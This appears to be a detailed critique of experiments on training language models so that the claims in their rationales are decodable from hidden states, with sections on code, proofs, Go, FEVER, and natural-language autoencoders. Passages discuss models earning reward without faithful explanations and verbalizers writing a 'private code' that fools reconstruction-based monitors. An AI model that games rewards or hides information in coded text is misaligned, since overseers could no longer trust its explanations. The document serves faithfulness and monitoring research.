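In the first run, a manual review of 20 explanations from each model found that none described the program's behaviour correctly, whether or not the model was trained with the consistency loss. The counts of correct claim values with and without the loss were also similar, at 4 and 5 of 20 for running time, 10 and 11 for memory use, and 17 in both cases for bugs.

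The text from this run was hard to judge because of a fault in the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens and back. Ananthula and Kumarappan had written their own, which treated whole words as tokens and produced output like "Computesprefixsumarray. O(n) time and O(n) space". The models also appeared to produce the right claim tags only 2.2% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with GPT-2's standard tokenizer, which splits text into common fragments of words. The model now wrote fluent, multi-sentence English, and about 98% of the claim tags were correct. The first tokenizer had caused the garbled output. The second run is not an exact replication, because it used 19 reconstructed templates instead of 60, but it is much better evidence about the quality of the text.

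The re-run measured the text with BLEU-1, which counts how many words a generated text shares with a reference text. If the generated text has c words, m of which match words in the reference, and the reference has r words, then

BLEU-1 = (m / c) × min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

A word counts as a match no more often than it occurs in the reference, and the second factor lowers the score of texts that are too short. The measure ignores word order and meaning. Suppose the reference is "Sorts the list in quadratic time and constant space" and a model writes "Sums the list in linear time and constant space". Seven of the nine words match, so BLEU-1 is 0.78, although the explanation is wrong about what the program does and how long it takes.

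| GPT-2 model | Consistency loss | Coupling | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | yes | 1.000 | .294 |
| Pretrained | no | .185 | .296 |
| From scratch | yes | 1.000 | .286 |
| From scratch | no | – | .407 |

The pretrained model learned from general text before it saw these programs, while the other model started with random weights. The consistency loss had almost no effect on the pretrained model's BLEU-1. With or without the loss, 98.3% of its claim tags were correct, so the high coupling can't be the reason they were correct.

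The loss had even less effect on the scores during training. After 5, 10 and 20 epochs, the pretrained model's BLEU-1 was .275, .321 and .294 with the loss, and .276, .322 and .296 without it. The scores never differed by more than .002, although coupling was 1.000 with the loss and about .2 without it.

For the model trained from scratch, BLEU-1 was .121 lower with the consistency loss. This comparison is weak evidence that making the claims decodable harmed the text, because it rests on one run of each kind. The difference disappeared when Ananthula and Kumarappan trained each kind of model three times with different random seeds. Average BLEU-1 was then .183 with the loss and .178 without it for the model trained from scratch, and .191 and .182 for the pretrained model. The scores with the loss varied by .047 from scratch and .017 for the pretrained model, so neither difference in averages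 means much. Coupling averaged 1.000 with the loss for both kinds of model, but without it only .339 from scratch and .393 for the pretrained model.

Ananthula and Kumarappan designed the three-seed comparison to test whether the explanations were poor because the models lacked capacity. Both models had the same 124-million-parameter architecture, but one was pretrained and the other trained from scratch. Pretraining sped up early learning, with a next-token loss of 1.19 after one epoch against 2.59 from scratch, but it did not improve the final text. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the training objective is the problem, not capacity. The comparison does rule out a lack of pretraining as the cause, but it covers only one small model size. Pretraining could also do little for accuracy if the training text was about other programs.

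The explanations stated the right running time in about 18% of the reviewed cases, while guessing among three possibilities would have been right 33% of the time. The 18% figure is more informative than BLEU-1, which doesn't measure accuracy. Pretrained and from-scratch models performed alike, and no explanation reproduced the program's reference explanation.

### Training on explanations of other programs

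The training data most likely caused these errors. The templates produced a true and a mismatched explanation for each program, and Ananthula and Kumarappan trained their models with next-token prediction on the mismatched ones. A model that learned this task perfectly would respond to a program with a fluent explanation of something else, as their models did.

The model explained a Caesar cipher program, which encodes a message by shifting its letters, as one that finds the longest palindrome in a string, and described a bug in its final line. It explained a test of whether a number is prime as a recursive binary search. Both explanations name a specific function and describe it in detail, which suggests that the model had memorised explanations from training and was reproducing them for the wrong programs.

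The next-token loss is consistent with this. In a related set of runs it ended at about 0.062, or a typical probability of e^(−0.062) ≈ 0.94 for each correct token. A model could reach such a low loss on mismatched text if only the beginning of each explanation was hard to predict. Once an explanation has opened with "Computes the sum", a model that has memorised it can predict nearly all the rest.

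Training on mismatched explanations may also explain why the stated running times were right less often than chance. Suppose nine programs are split evenly among three running times, and each is paired at random with an explanation of one of the other eight. Only two of those eight have the same running time, so a model that learned this pattern would be right 25% of the time, below the 33% expected by chance. The actual templates may have been less evenly distributed, and some explanations may not have mentioned a running time at all. Still, learning from mismatched text explains a below-chance score better than a failure to learn does.

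Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that the explanations are "unfaithful partly by training-data design". They argue that the main finding still holds because increasing the weight of the consistency loss didn't make the explanations match the programs. They report no run in which the models were trained on matching explanations, so the experiment can't show what the consistency loss does in that case.

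A better test would train models on true explanations, with and without the consistency loss, and compare how often their explanations state the running time correctly. It would need programs from templates absent from training, since a model could otherwise memorise the right explanation for each template. It would also need a task on which the model without the loss makes a moderate number of mistakes. The manual review in the published experiment could not have detected a small benefit, because every model's explanations failed it.

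### Which explanations the heads received

The coupling figures probably come from explanations that the researchers supplied. If so, they don't show that the heads recovered the right running time from the same explanations that stated the wrong one, which would be the most striking result. Ananthula and Kumarappan don't say outright that the code explanations were supplied. But they describe it as a strength of a different experiment, on artificial data, that the model had to generate the rationale before the head received its hidden states, which implies that their other experiments used supplied text.

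If so, coupling and explanation quality were measured on different texts. A coupling of 98.6% means that the heads recovered the claims while the model processed a supplied explanation, whereas the 18% comes from explanations the model wrote itself. A head trained on supplied explanations might work equally well on generated ones, but that would need to be tested.

The swap test gives a further reason for doubt. When the researchers replaced the explanation, the heads' predictions almost always followed the new one. The heads must therefore have learned from explanations that agreed with their labels, because unrelated explanations would have been useless for predicting the labels. The heads may have received the true explanations, or the labels may have belonged to the explanation instead of the program.

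In the selection-sort case, a head that bases its prediction on the content of the explanation would probably predict O(n), the wrong answer given there. The correct tag, O(n²), could have come straight from the code, so the hidden states of the explanation might not contain the correct answer in a form that the head could recover.

One variant of the experiment provides some evidence that the hidden states of a wrong explanation can contain correct facts about the program. Ananthula and Kumarappan used the three-claim version and blocked attention from the claim tokens to the code, so that information about the program could reach the claims only through the explanation's positions. The claims were still 80% accurate. In a manual review of 20 outputs, 7 had correct claims and none had correct prose. Without the restriction, all 20 outputs had correct claims. But the review comes from the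 first run, which used the faulty tokenizer, and a model could sometimes get the claims right by giving common values.

### Whether the loss could have changed the text

Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that no weighting of the consistency loss, L_cons, could have fixed the explanations, because L_cons applies only to a representation and only L_LM "has a gradient path to emitted tokens". To test this, they trained the pretrained GPT-2 with six values of the weight λ_cons, using a single random seed, and coupling was 1.000 every time.

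| λ_cons | BLEU-1 | Prose accuracy | Next-token loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .201 | .30 | .0624 | .000039 |
| 5 | .205 | .25 | .0623 | .000007 |
| 25 | .207 | .25 | .0623 | .000001 |
| 100 | .215 | .25 | .0625 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | .219 | .30 | .0622 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | .200 | .20 | .0631 | about 0 |

Neither BLEU-1 nor prose accuracy improves steadily as the weight increases. Prose accuracy ranges from .20 to .30, but the round values suggest that each figure is based on about 20 explanations. If so, the highest and lowest figures differ by only two explanations.

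The argument from gradients is too strong, though. The consistency head and the output head use hidden states from the same layers, so when L_cons changes the weights of those layers, it can also change the next-token probabilities. But L_cons has no target for the words, so nothing in it makes these changes improve the text.

A small invented model shows the difference. Let x be 1 for a quadratic program and −1 for a linear one. The model has a single shared weight θ, and its hidden state is h = θx. The consistency head can recover the running time more easily when θ is larger, so training on L_cons increases θ. The output head again chooses between "repeated" and "one" as the next word. Suppose the score for "repeated" exceeds the score for "one" by 3h − 1.

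If θ is 0.2, the difference for the quadratic program is 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. "Repeated" has a probability of 0.40, so the model writes "one". If L_cons increases θ to 0.6, the difference becomes 0.8, the probability rises to 0.69, and the model correctly writes "repeated". L_cons has then improved the text without scoring its words. For the linear program, the difference at θ = 0.6 is −2.8, so the model correctly writes "one".

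If the difference were −3h − 1 instead, the same change in θ would make the text worse, because the model would write "one" for the quadratic program and "repeated" for the linear one. If the output head gave h no weight, the change would have no effect. The result depends on how L_LM trains the output head to use the hidden state. When the training explanations match their programs, "repeated" tends to follow quadratic code, so using h lowers L_LM. When the explanations are unrelated to the programs, h doesn't help to predict the next word, and L_LM pushes the weight on h towards zero. The mismatched data alone could therefore explain why the consistency loss had no effect on accuracy.

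The six runs were also limited in what they could test, because the consistency loss had almost no error left to correct after the first of the 20 epochs. Coupling reached 1.000 within that epoch. The gradient of L_cons with respect to each of the head's scores is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the right label, 0 for the others), so once the head gives the right label a probability of 0.99996, the gradient's magnitude is at most 0.00004.

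Increasing λ_cons did not solve this, because the loss shrank as its weight grew. Multiplying the two gives 0.000039 for a weight of 1, 0.000035 for a weight of 5 and 0.000025 for a weight of 25. Ananthula and Kumarappan likewise say that λ_cons multiplies a gradient that has already vanished. Their optimiser, AdamW, also adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, so a loss 10,000 times larger does not produce steps 10,000 times larger.

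The runs therefore compared stronger and weaker pressure at the start of training, after which every model spent a long period learning to predict mismatched text. They show that increasing the weight of a loss does little once that loss is low. Testing sustained pressure would require claims that take longer to learn, or a head that the researcher resets whenever it becomes too accurate.

In another variant, the heads received the model's next-token probabilities at each position in the explanation instead of its hidden states, so the gradient did pass through the output head. With twelve claims, coupling was only 55.0% and the swap score was −0.033, about the same as for heads trained on random labels. The heads evidently could not extract the claims from the probabilities, although heads given hidden states were almost perfectly accurate. Ananthula and Kumarappan did not repeat this variant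 with the standard tokenizer, so they have no reliable measure of its effect on the text. When they also removed L_LM from the explanation tokens, the model stopped producing readable text by the third epoch.

### Other losses on hidden states

Results with a different loss on hidden states also conflict with a general claim that such losses can't affect what a model writes. LLM-JEPA, a training method from 2025, treats a text description and the corresponding code as two views of the same content. According to *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), LLM-JEPA keeps the next-token loss and adds a loss that trains the model to predict its representation of one view from its representation of the other. The code experiment also combined a next-token loss with a loss on hidden states.

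The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that LLM-JEPA significantly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on three benchmarks: NL-RX (turning descriptions into text-matching patterns), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Spider (turning questions into database queries). *DLLM-JEPA* adapts the idea to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and reports gains for every combination of task and architecture tested.

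These benchmarks score answers, not explanations, and the added loss compares two representations instead of predicting a label. The results still show that a loss on hidden states can improve a model's output. LLM-JEPA depends on texts that naturally belong together, such as a program and its documentation. In the code experiment, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained next-token prediction on texts that did not naturally belong together.

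*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that an additional loss on representations helps once the main loss supplies structure relevant to the task, and notes a similar pattern in multi-task learning and reinforcement learning. For LLM-JEPA, next-token prediction on matching texts supplies that structure. In the code experiment, next-token prediction gave the model no useful connection between the program and its explanation, so the consistency loss had little structure to work with.

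*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) reports that strong alignment between representations of matching texts "does not necessarily lead to accurate, stable predictions". Its method stores earlier training pairs and reuses relevant ones, giving the model more practice at both aligning representations and predicting tokens. It consistently outperformed LLM-JEPA on the same three benchmarks and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. Because the method adds both kinds of practice, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better alignment from that of more practice predicting tokens.

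### The scope of the conclusion

Ananthula and Kumarappan claim that an explanation can be about something other than its verified claim even when the rationale's hidden states contain decodable information. They call such explanations "unfaithful" only in a looser sense, meaning that the prose and the tag refer to different algorithms. Their conclusion does not cover whether the prose reflects the computation behind the tag. They say that testing this would require intervening on a fluent pretrained model while it generates an explanation.

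One clear counterexample, even one the researchers constructed, is enough to show that something is not sufficient. The code experiment comes close to providing one, but it is uncertain which explanations the heads received. The experiment gives much weaker support to the claim that the failure is "structural", because every model learned from mismatched explanations and the consistency loss had little effect after the first epoch.

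Ananthula and Kumarappan propose using reinforcement learning to reward the text directly. The model would write a rationale and a claim, the verifier would score the claim, and training would make high-scoring outputs more likely. They recommend still testing the hidden states, in case the model learns to earn the reward without explaining its answer faithfully. For example, the selection-sort output would have earned the full reward if only its claim tags were scored, because they were all correct.

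## Proofs, Go positions and fact-checking under the same training

The code experiment scored both the consistency head and the explanations. Ananthula and Kumarappan used the same training in four other settings but did not judge the explanations there. Their "generation accuracy" in these settings is how often the model produces the right claim, usually a single token such as VERIFIES or FAILS, so a high figure is not evidence that the rationale before the claim is good.

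They arrange their tests in a sequence from weaker to stronger evidence of faithful reasoning, which they call a diagnostic ladder.

| Test | What it checks | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | Whether the model's claim is correct | The model may not have used the rationale |
| Head accuracy | Whether the head recovers the verifier's label | The model may not use that information |
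| Swap test | Whether the head's prediction changes with the text | The head may recognise templates |
| Controls, such as random labels | Whether the head succeeds without useful information | Passing them does not show that the model uses the label |
| Activation patching | Whether changing hidden states changes the claim | The result depends on a careful baseline |

The final step is to judge the explanation itself, and only the code experiment includes it.

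### An artificial task with eight cases

Each synthetic example belongs to one of eight cases. The case determines the claim, and a template supplies a matching rationale. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a two-layer transformer on 512 examples for 5 epochs, then repeated the experiment with 5,120 examples and 30 epochs. Depending on the version, the consistency head averaged the hidden states of the rationale, the whole sequence or some earlier tokens.

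| Head trained on | Claim accuracy, short run (%) | Claim accuracy, long run (%) | Head accuracy, short run (%) | Head accuracy, long run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no consistency loss) | 75.0 | 100 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Rationale | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole sequence | 93.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Earlier tokens | 61.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After the long run, every model gave the right claim every time, so there were no differences in claim accuracy for head accuracy to predict. After the short run, two of the three models with perfect head accuracy made more mistakes than the model trained without the consistency loss. In another run, where rationales for different cases shared about half their words, the whole-sequence model had perfect head accuracy but only 81.25% claim accuracy, while the model trained without the loss had 4.69% head accuracy and 100% claim accuracy.

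In a further version, the model wrote the rationale itself and then gave a number as its claim. The consistency loss raised the head's accuracy on the number's range from 4.1% to 100%. The closest measure of the text in these four settings is the share of all tokens that the model got right, which was 82.0% without the loss and 81.7% with it. The typical error in the number was also about the same, at 0.012 without the loss and 0.013 with it. Another model, trained with the consistency loss but not on the number, also had a head with 100% accuracy, but its typical error was 0.31.

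### What activation patching changed

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another to test whether a model uses the information in them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, one in which a linguist will see a student and one in which an actor will. Both end with "the student will be seen by the ___". If copying a hidden state from the linguist prompt into the actor prompt changes the model's answer to "linguist", the model used information in that hidden state.

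Ananthula and Kumarappan applied the method to 64 pairs of examples for each model in the synthetic task:

1. They ran the model on an example of case A and saved the hidden states of the rationale tokens after each layer.
2. They ran it on an example of case B, but after one chosen layer they replaced the rationale tokens' hidden states with the saved ones. Any later layers then ran as usual.
3. They looked at the model's most probable next token just before the claim, to see whether it was A's claim or B's.

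The table gives the results of replacing the hidden states after the first of the two layers.

| Head trained on | Model gives A's claim (%) | Model gives B's claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no consistency loss) | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| Rationale | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| Whole sequence | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| Earlier tokens | 73.4 | 25.0 |

The consistency loss made the claim depend more on these hidden states. With 64 pairs, the standard error of each figure is at most about 6 points, so the choice of pairs can't explain the difference. But each row comes from a single trained model, and another training run might give different figures.

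Replacing the rationale's hidden states after the second and last layer never changed the claim in any model. The architecture guarantees this, because the output head uses only the hidden state just before the claim, which the researchers did not replace. In the Go experiment below, the consistency head uses the same hidden states as the output head, and it probably does here too. If so, its accuracy describes last-layer states that cannot affect the claim, while the patching results describe states after the first layer.

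The 31% for the model without the loss is also hard to interpret. Ananthula and Kumarappan say that this model "stopped reading rationales", but in the first layer, the token before the claim can gather information from the words of B's rationale before any replacement. A model that does this will give B's claim even if it relies entirely on the rationale.

Patching can also put a model in states that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched hidden states often differ from those the model produces naturally and can activate otherwise dormant pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over how common such pathways are in practice. The synthetic test copies whole hidden states from a real run, which is milder than multiplying a feature several times over, but it still combines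 states from two different examples. In one of the 64 pairs for the earlier-tokens model, patching produced a claim that belonged to neither example.

### Heads that nobody trained

With eight cases, random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. The heads of the models without the consistency loss scored 3.9%, 8.8% and 4.69%. The first score is 5 correct answers out of 128, where guessing would give about 16. A head trained on useless information should do about as well as guessing, so a lack of useful information alone doesn't explain these scores.

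The heads probably kept their random starting weights, as they seem to have done in the code experiment. Ananthula and Kumarappan say that the Go versions without the consistency loss train only other parts of the model, and for the proofs they set the weight of the loss to zero. An untrained head might always be wrong, even if the hidden states separated the eight cases perfectly and a little training would have made the head always right. For example, it might label every rationale for case 1 as case 4, every rationale for case 2 as case 7, and so on.

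The patching results suggest that the hidden states of the model without the loss carried some information about the case. Copying them changed the claim to A's in 20 of 64 pairs, and the model never gave a claim belonging to a third case.

### Proofs that disagree with their rationales

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the LeanCheck setting, each example has a simple theorem, a proposed proof, a short rationale and a claim about whether Lean accepts the proof. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained GPT-2 on 1,000 examples for three epochs and tested it on 200. They made the failing proofs by altering correct ones in seven ways, such as citing a rule about multiplication to prove that a + b = b + a.

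They then paired proofs with rationales that contradicted Lean's verdicts. In one example, the task is to prove "p and q" from hp, a proof of p, and hq, a proof of q. Lean accepts "And.intro hp hq", which combines the two, and rejects "hp" alone. The researchers paired the accepted proof with the objection that proving p is not enough to prove "p and q", and the rejected proof with a favorable rationale. The last two columns of the table show whether the head's prediction matched the proof or the rationale.

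| Head trained on | Head accuracy (%) | Claim accuracy (%) | Matches the rationale (%) | Matches the proof (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no consistency loss) | 51.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Rationale | 100 | 64.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Proof | 100 | 91.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Whole sequence | 100 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Random labels | 41.0 | 77.5 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| Wrong span | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

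Ananthula and Kumarappan call the contrast between the rationale head and the proof head their cleanest result. Half of it was inevitable, because the proof comes before the rationale and its hidden states cannot contain anything about the rationale. The rationale's hidden states could have contained information about the proof, but the rationale head still predicted FAILS for an accepted proof with a negative rationale. It therefore recovered the verdict stated in the rationale rather than Lean's result.

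Such a head might be useful for checking rationales. If Lean accepts a proof but the head predicts FAILS, the rationale is probably wrong, so comparing the head's predictions with Lean's results would distinguish accurate rationales from inaccurate ones. But the researchers wrote all of these rationales and did not test the head on any from the model. In this case, reading the rationale would work as well.

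Three models had perfect head accuracy, but their claims were right 64.0%, 91.5% and 99.0% of the time. As elsewhere in these settings, these figures measure the accuracy of one short claim, and nobody scored the quality of explanations. The model whose head learned random labels was right more often (77.5%) than the one whose head was perfect on the rationale (64.0%). That gap is about three standard errors for 200 examples, but it comes from only one run of each model.

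The results offer some support for a connection, since claim accuracy averaged 85% in the three models with perfect heads and 59% in the other four, which include a second model without the consistency loss. The results also seem to conflict with the paper's statement that "a loss on the representation has no lever on generation", because adding the consistency loss over the whole sequence raised claim accuracy from 52.5% to 99.0%. However, training was short, and the model without the loss was still close to guessing. In the synthetic task, longer training brought the same kind of model from 75% to 100%.

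Patching gave less clear results for the proofs than for the synthetic task. Copying the rationale's hidden states moved the rationale head's score by 11.58, which was 4.52 more than copying those of random tokens. The head was trained on exactly those states, so this is unsurprising, and the model's own score for the claim is more relevant. Copying the rationale's states moved that score by 9.77 more than copying those of random tokens, compared with 5.10 more in the model trained without the loss. But the difference was 10.74 in the model whose head learned from the wrong span, so the effect doesn't seem to come from making the rationale decodable.

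### Labels in the wording

The rationale head may have needed very little information about proofs, because it could reach 100% by learning which phrases go with which label. The researchers drew each approving rationale from a pool of four phrases for the relevant kind of theorem, and each disapproving one from a pool of five for the relevant kind of error. With six kinds of theorem and seven kinds of error, there are at most 24 approving and 35 disapproving phrases. Each appears about 14 to 22 times in the training data on average.

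*RORA* (2024) calls this problem label leakage. A rationale that restates the answer makes the answer easier to predict but explains nothing. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) found a probable case in e-SNLI, a collection of human explanations of whether one sentence implies another. A model given only the words that annotators had marked as reasons predicted the label correctly almost 100% of the time. The annotators had followed different instructions depending on the label they had chosen.

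Ananthula and Kumarappan reply that the overlapping rationales in the synthetic task and the seven kinds of error rule out trivial verbal shortcuts. But rationales that share half their words still differ in the other half, and each kind of error has its own pool of disapproving phrases. They also found that head accuracy fell to about 12.5% when they paired synthetic rationales with random claims, which they take as evidence that the head uses the rationale's content rather than memorised patterns. But a head that had memorised every phrase would also fall to chance, because its predictions would no longer be related to the labels.

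The paper also compares proofs that differ in a single line, and the trained heads distinguished the two proofs in all 100 pairs. According to the paper, both proofs in a pair have the same rationale, but in its printed example one has an approving rationale and the other a disapproving one. If all the pairs are like that example, the wording of the rationales is again enough to explain the result. If the rationales were identical, the rationale head must have used the proof, which is hard to reconcile with its behavior on the crossed examples.

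A classifier trained only on the words would help to show whether the head's accuracy reflects more than the wording. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained classifiers on word counts to recognise the kind of operation in a passage of reasoning, then compared them with probes on the averaged hidden states. The probes did better overall in all three models, but word counts were slightly better at recognising when a problem was being broken into parts, because those passages use stock phrases. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes a similar comparison with deliberately misleading wording. Word counts alone might well score 100% on LeanCheck's phrases, in which case the head's accuracy would show only that GPT-2's hidden states preserve the words.

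### Ten ranges of winning chances

Ananthula and Kumarappan took 3,748 positions from 954 Go games and divided Black's chances of winning, as estimated by the open-source Go program KataGo, into ten ranges of about ten percentage points each. They trained a small transformer from scratch on sequences containing a list of stones, a commentary and a claim token that names the range. The consistency head predicts the range from the averaged hidden states of the commentary.

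The head was right 81.1% of the time with the consistency loss and 25.1% without it. The paper labels these figures "claim-bin accuracy", but they measure the head's predictions. It does not report how often the model itself produced the right claim token.

The 25.1% is the score of an untrained head. A second untrained head, in a model trained only to predict tokens, scored 1.6%. The uneven spread of positions across ranges can explain this gap, since the highest and lowest ranges together make up 56% of the positions. An untrained head that mostly picks one of those two could be right about a quarter of the time, while one that mostly picks a rare middle range would almost always be wrong. Always choosing the most common range would score at least 28%, which is a better baseline for the 81.1% than an untrained head's score.

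The model also estimated Black's winning chance as a number, and these estimates were about equally accurate with and without the consistency loss. Their correlation with KataGo's figures was 0.994 with the loss and 0.995 without it. This may not show much skill at Go, because the estimate uses the hidden state at the claim token, which already gives the range. Always guessing the midpoint of the correct range would produce an average error of 2.5 percentage points if the true values were evenly spread within it. The model's average error was 2.8 points with the loss and 2.7 without it.

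When the researchers swapped in a different commentary, the trained heads' predictions matched the new commentary's label 52% to 55% of the time, the original label about 14% of the time, and neither about a third of the time. The heads' predictions depend on the commentary, but much less consistently than in the proof experiment.

How to interpret this depends on who wrote the commentary, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to its description of the data, templates produced the small model's commentary from the balance of stones, control of the centre and KataGo's own win probability. Elsewhere it calls the commentary authentic expert analysis and prints a human review as an example from the training data. If templates wrote the win probability into the text, the head only had to recover it from there.

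In a related experiment with human-written reviews, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained heads for nine claims on GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. After four epochs, the head for the winning-chance range was right 31.5% of the time. The comparison with 81.1% is loose because this experiment had only 1,000 training positions and differed in other ways. Still, a far larger model did much worse with human-written reviews, as one would expect if the templates revealed the answer.

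The paper prints Go commentary only from models trained without the consistency loss, so its Go experiments cannot show whether the loss improves explanations. SmolLM-3B, a small open model, kept repeating "which is a ko" for an empty board. (A ko is a situation in which players could recapture the same stone for ever.) OpenAI's o4-mini got the positions and colours of stones wrong on a board with only four of them.

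### Checking statements against evidence

FEVER is a collection of short statements, each with a passage from Wikipedia that supports it, refutes it or does not settle it. Each sequence in this experiment contains the evidence, the statement and then a verdict token, which takes the place of the claim. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a small transformer from scratch on 50,000 examples and tested it on 5,000. They also changed the evidence while keeping the statement fixed, to see whether the head's prediction matched the new label.

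| Head trained on | Head accuracy (%) | Verdict accuracy (%) | Matches the new label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and statement | 99.0 | 97.2 | 98.2 |
| Statement | 98.4 | 96.6 | – |
| Evidence | 44.0 | 81.2 | 42.2 |
| Nothing (no consistency loss) | 49.8 | 80.6 | 35.6 |

They conclude that using the evidence alone isolates "genuine evidence sensitivity" but lowers accuracy, while heads that can use the statement rely on its wording. The order of the text suggests a different explanation. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that averaging over a span in a left-to-right model combines hidden states computed only from the text up to each token. The evidence comes first, so its hidden states contain no information about the statement. A passage saying that Paris is the capital of France supports "Paris is in France" and refutes "Paris is the capital of Spain", so a head given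 only the passage cannot determine which verdict is correct.

The head trained on evidence can therefore learn only which passages tend to go with which label. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) treats such evidence-only cues in FEVER as a bias to remove. The swap results fit this explanation, because the head matches the new label about as often as it matched the original, as expected if new evidence leads to a new guess of about the same quality. The model gives its own verdict after both the evidence and the statement, so it can use both, and it was right 81.2% of the time. The low decodability results from where the head was placed, so it doesn't indicate what the model can output.

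The statement's wording gives away some labels. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that classifiers that saw only the statement did almost as well as the best systems with evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021) reports about 62% accuracy for such a classifier, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common label. But the statement's hidden states can also include information from the evidence before it, so a head that averages over them can use more than the wording. When only the evidence changed, the head matched the new label 98.2% of the time, which it could not have done if it ignored the evidence.

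In this run, the most accurate head was also the most sensitive to the evidence. Ananthula and Kumarappan found a trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity when they repeated the experiment with pretrained GPT-2. The head trained on everything was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 44% for the head trained on evidence. But when only the evidence changed, the head trained on everything matched the new label in 34% of cases, compared with 46% for the other.

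The figures above 96% are suspiciously high for a transformer with 16 million parameters and no pretraining. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a much larger pretrained model, scored 88.9% on FEVER with the evidence and 61.5% without it. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports about 86% for the standard BERT and 69% for a very small version. The test examples may have overlapped with the training examples, or something else in the text may have revealed the label.

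Verdict accuracy rose from 80.6% without the loss on hidden states to 97.2% with it. If the figures are sound, they are further evidence that such a loss can improve a model's output. The gain almost disappeared in pretrained GPT-2, whose verdicts were right 80% to 84% of the time although head accuracy ranged from 44% to 84%.

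## Decodable activations described by a separate model

In the experiments so far, the model that Ananthula and Kumarappan trained to make facts decodable also wrote the text. Researchers can also pass a model's hidden state to a second model, which describes it in words. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that these descriptions became much more accurate when extra training had made the relevant facts decodable in the first model.

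This is the best evidence that training for decodability can improve explanations, but the explanations are not rationales. A separate model writes them, and they describe the contents of a hidden state in the first model, called the target model, rather than giving reasons for an answer.

### Scoring a description by reconstruction

Dingeto's experiments build on a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, which in the original version both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes a hidden state h (also called an activation) and writes a text z. The reconstructor takes only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h and does not change the target model. Before this training, the verbalizer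 learns from summaries written by another language model, so that it starts out writing readable English.

The method is attractive because nobody has to label what a hidden state contains. If the reconstructor can rebuild h from the text, the text must carry a lot of information about h. Dingeto measures this with the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and rescales it:

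r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between mismatched pairs of reconstructions and hidden states. A score of 0 therefore means chance-level similarity, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

This score doesn't measure whether z is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a hidden state while describing it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their objective doesn't require the text's meaning to relate to the hidden state. Their autoencoders' reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same.

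*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how little a single false claim affects the reconstruction. One explanation correctly described a user as asking about trademark compliance, and changing "trademark" to "copyright" made it false. On average, changing one token turned the reconstructed vector by 1.6 degrees. The vector was already about 22 degrees from the true hidden state, and the turn was almost at right angles to that error. An exactly perpendicular turn would increase the error only to about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees.

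Making one claim in an explanation false increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting an explanation of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The true explanation gave a lower error than a version with one false claim 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, that is compatible with the 50% expected by chance.

### Changing one claim at a time

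Dingeto's audit tests whether the reconstruction depends on a particular claim. It changes that claim to a different value, leaves the rest of the explanation alone, and measures how far the score falls:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c changed)

Dingeto calls the claim grounded if the fall exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. A claim can be true or false whether or not it is grounded.

One example uses a synthetic "sandbox" of short stories built from templates, so every fact is known. A small transformer reads each story, and the verbalizer receives a single hidden state from partway through. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. After the point where the hidden state was taken, she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's explanation, which scored 0.94, described Mia at the market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell.

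| Detail | Story | Explanation | Fall in score when changed | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | No |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | Yes |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | Yes |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | Yes |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | No |

Three false claims affected the score, while the only true one made almost no difference. "Paint" is especially odd because the hidden state came from before the activity and could not have contained it. The reconstructor must have learned to treat the word as a signal for something else. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found it in all five sandbox runs with standard training. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

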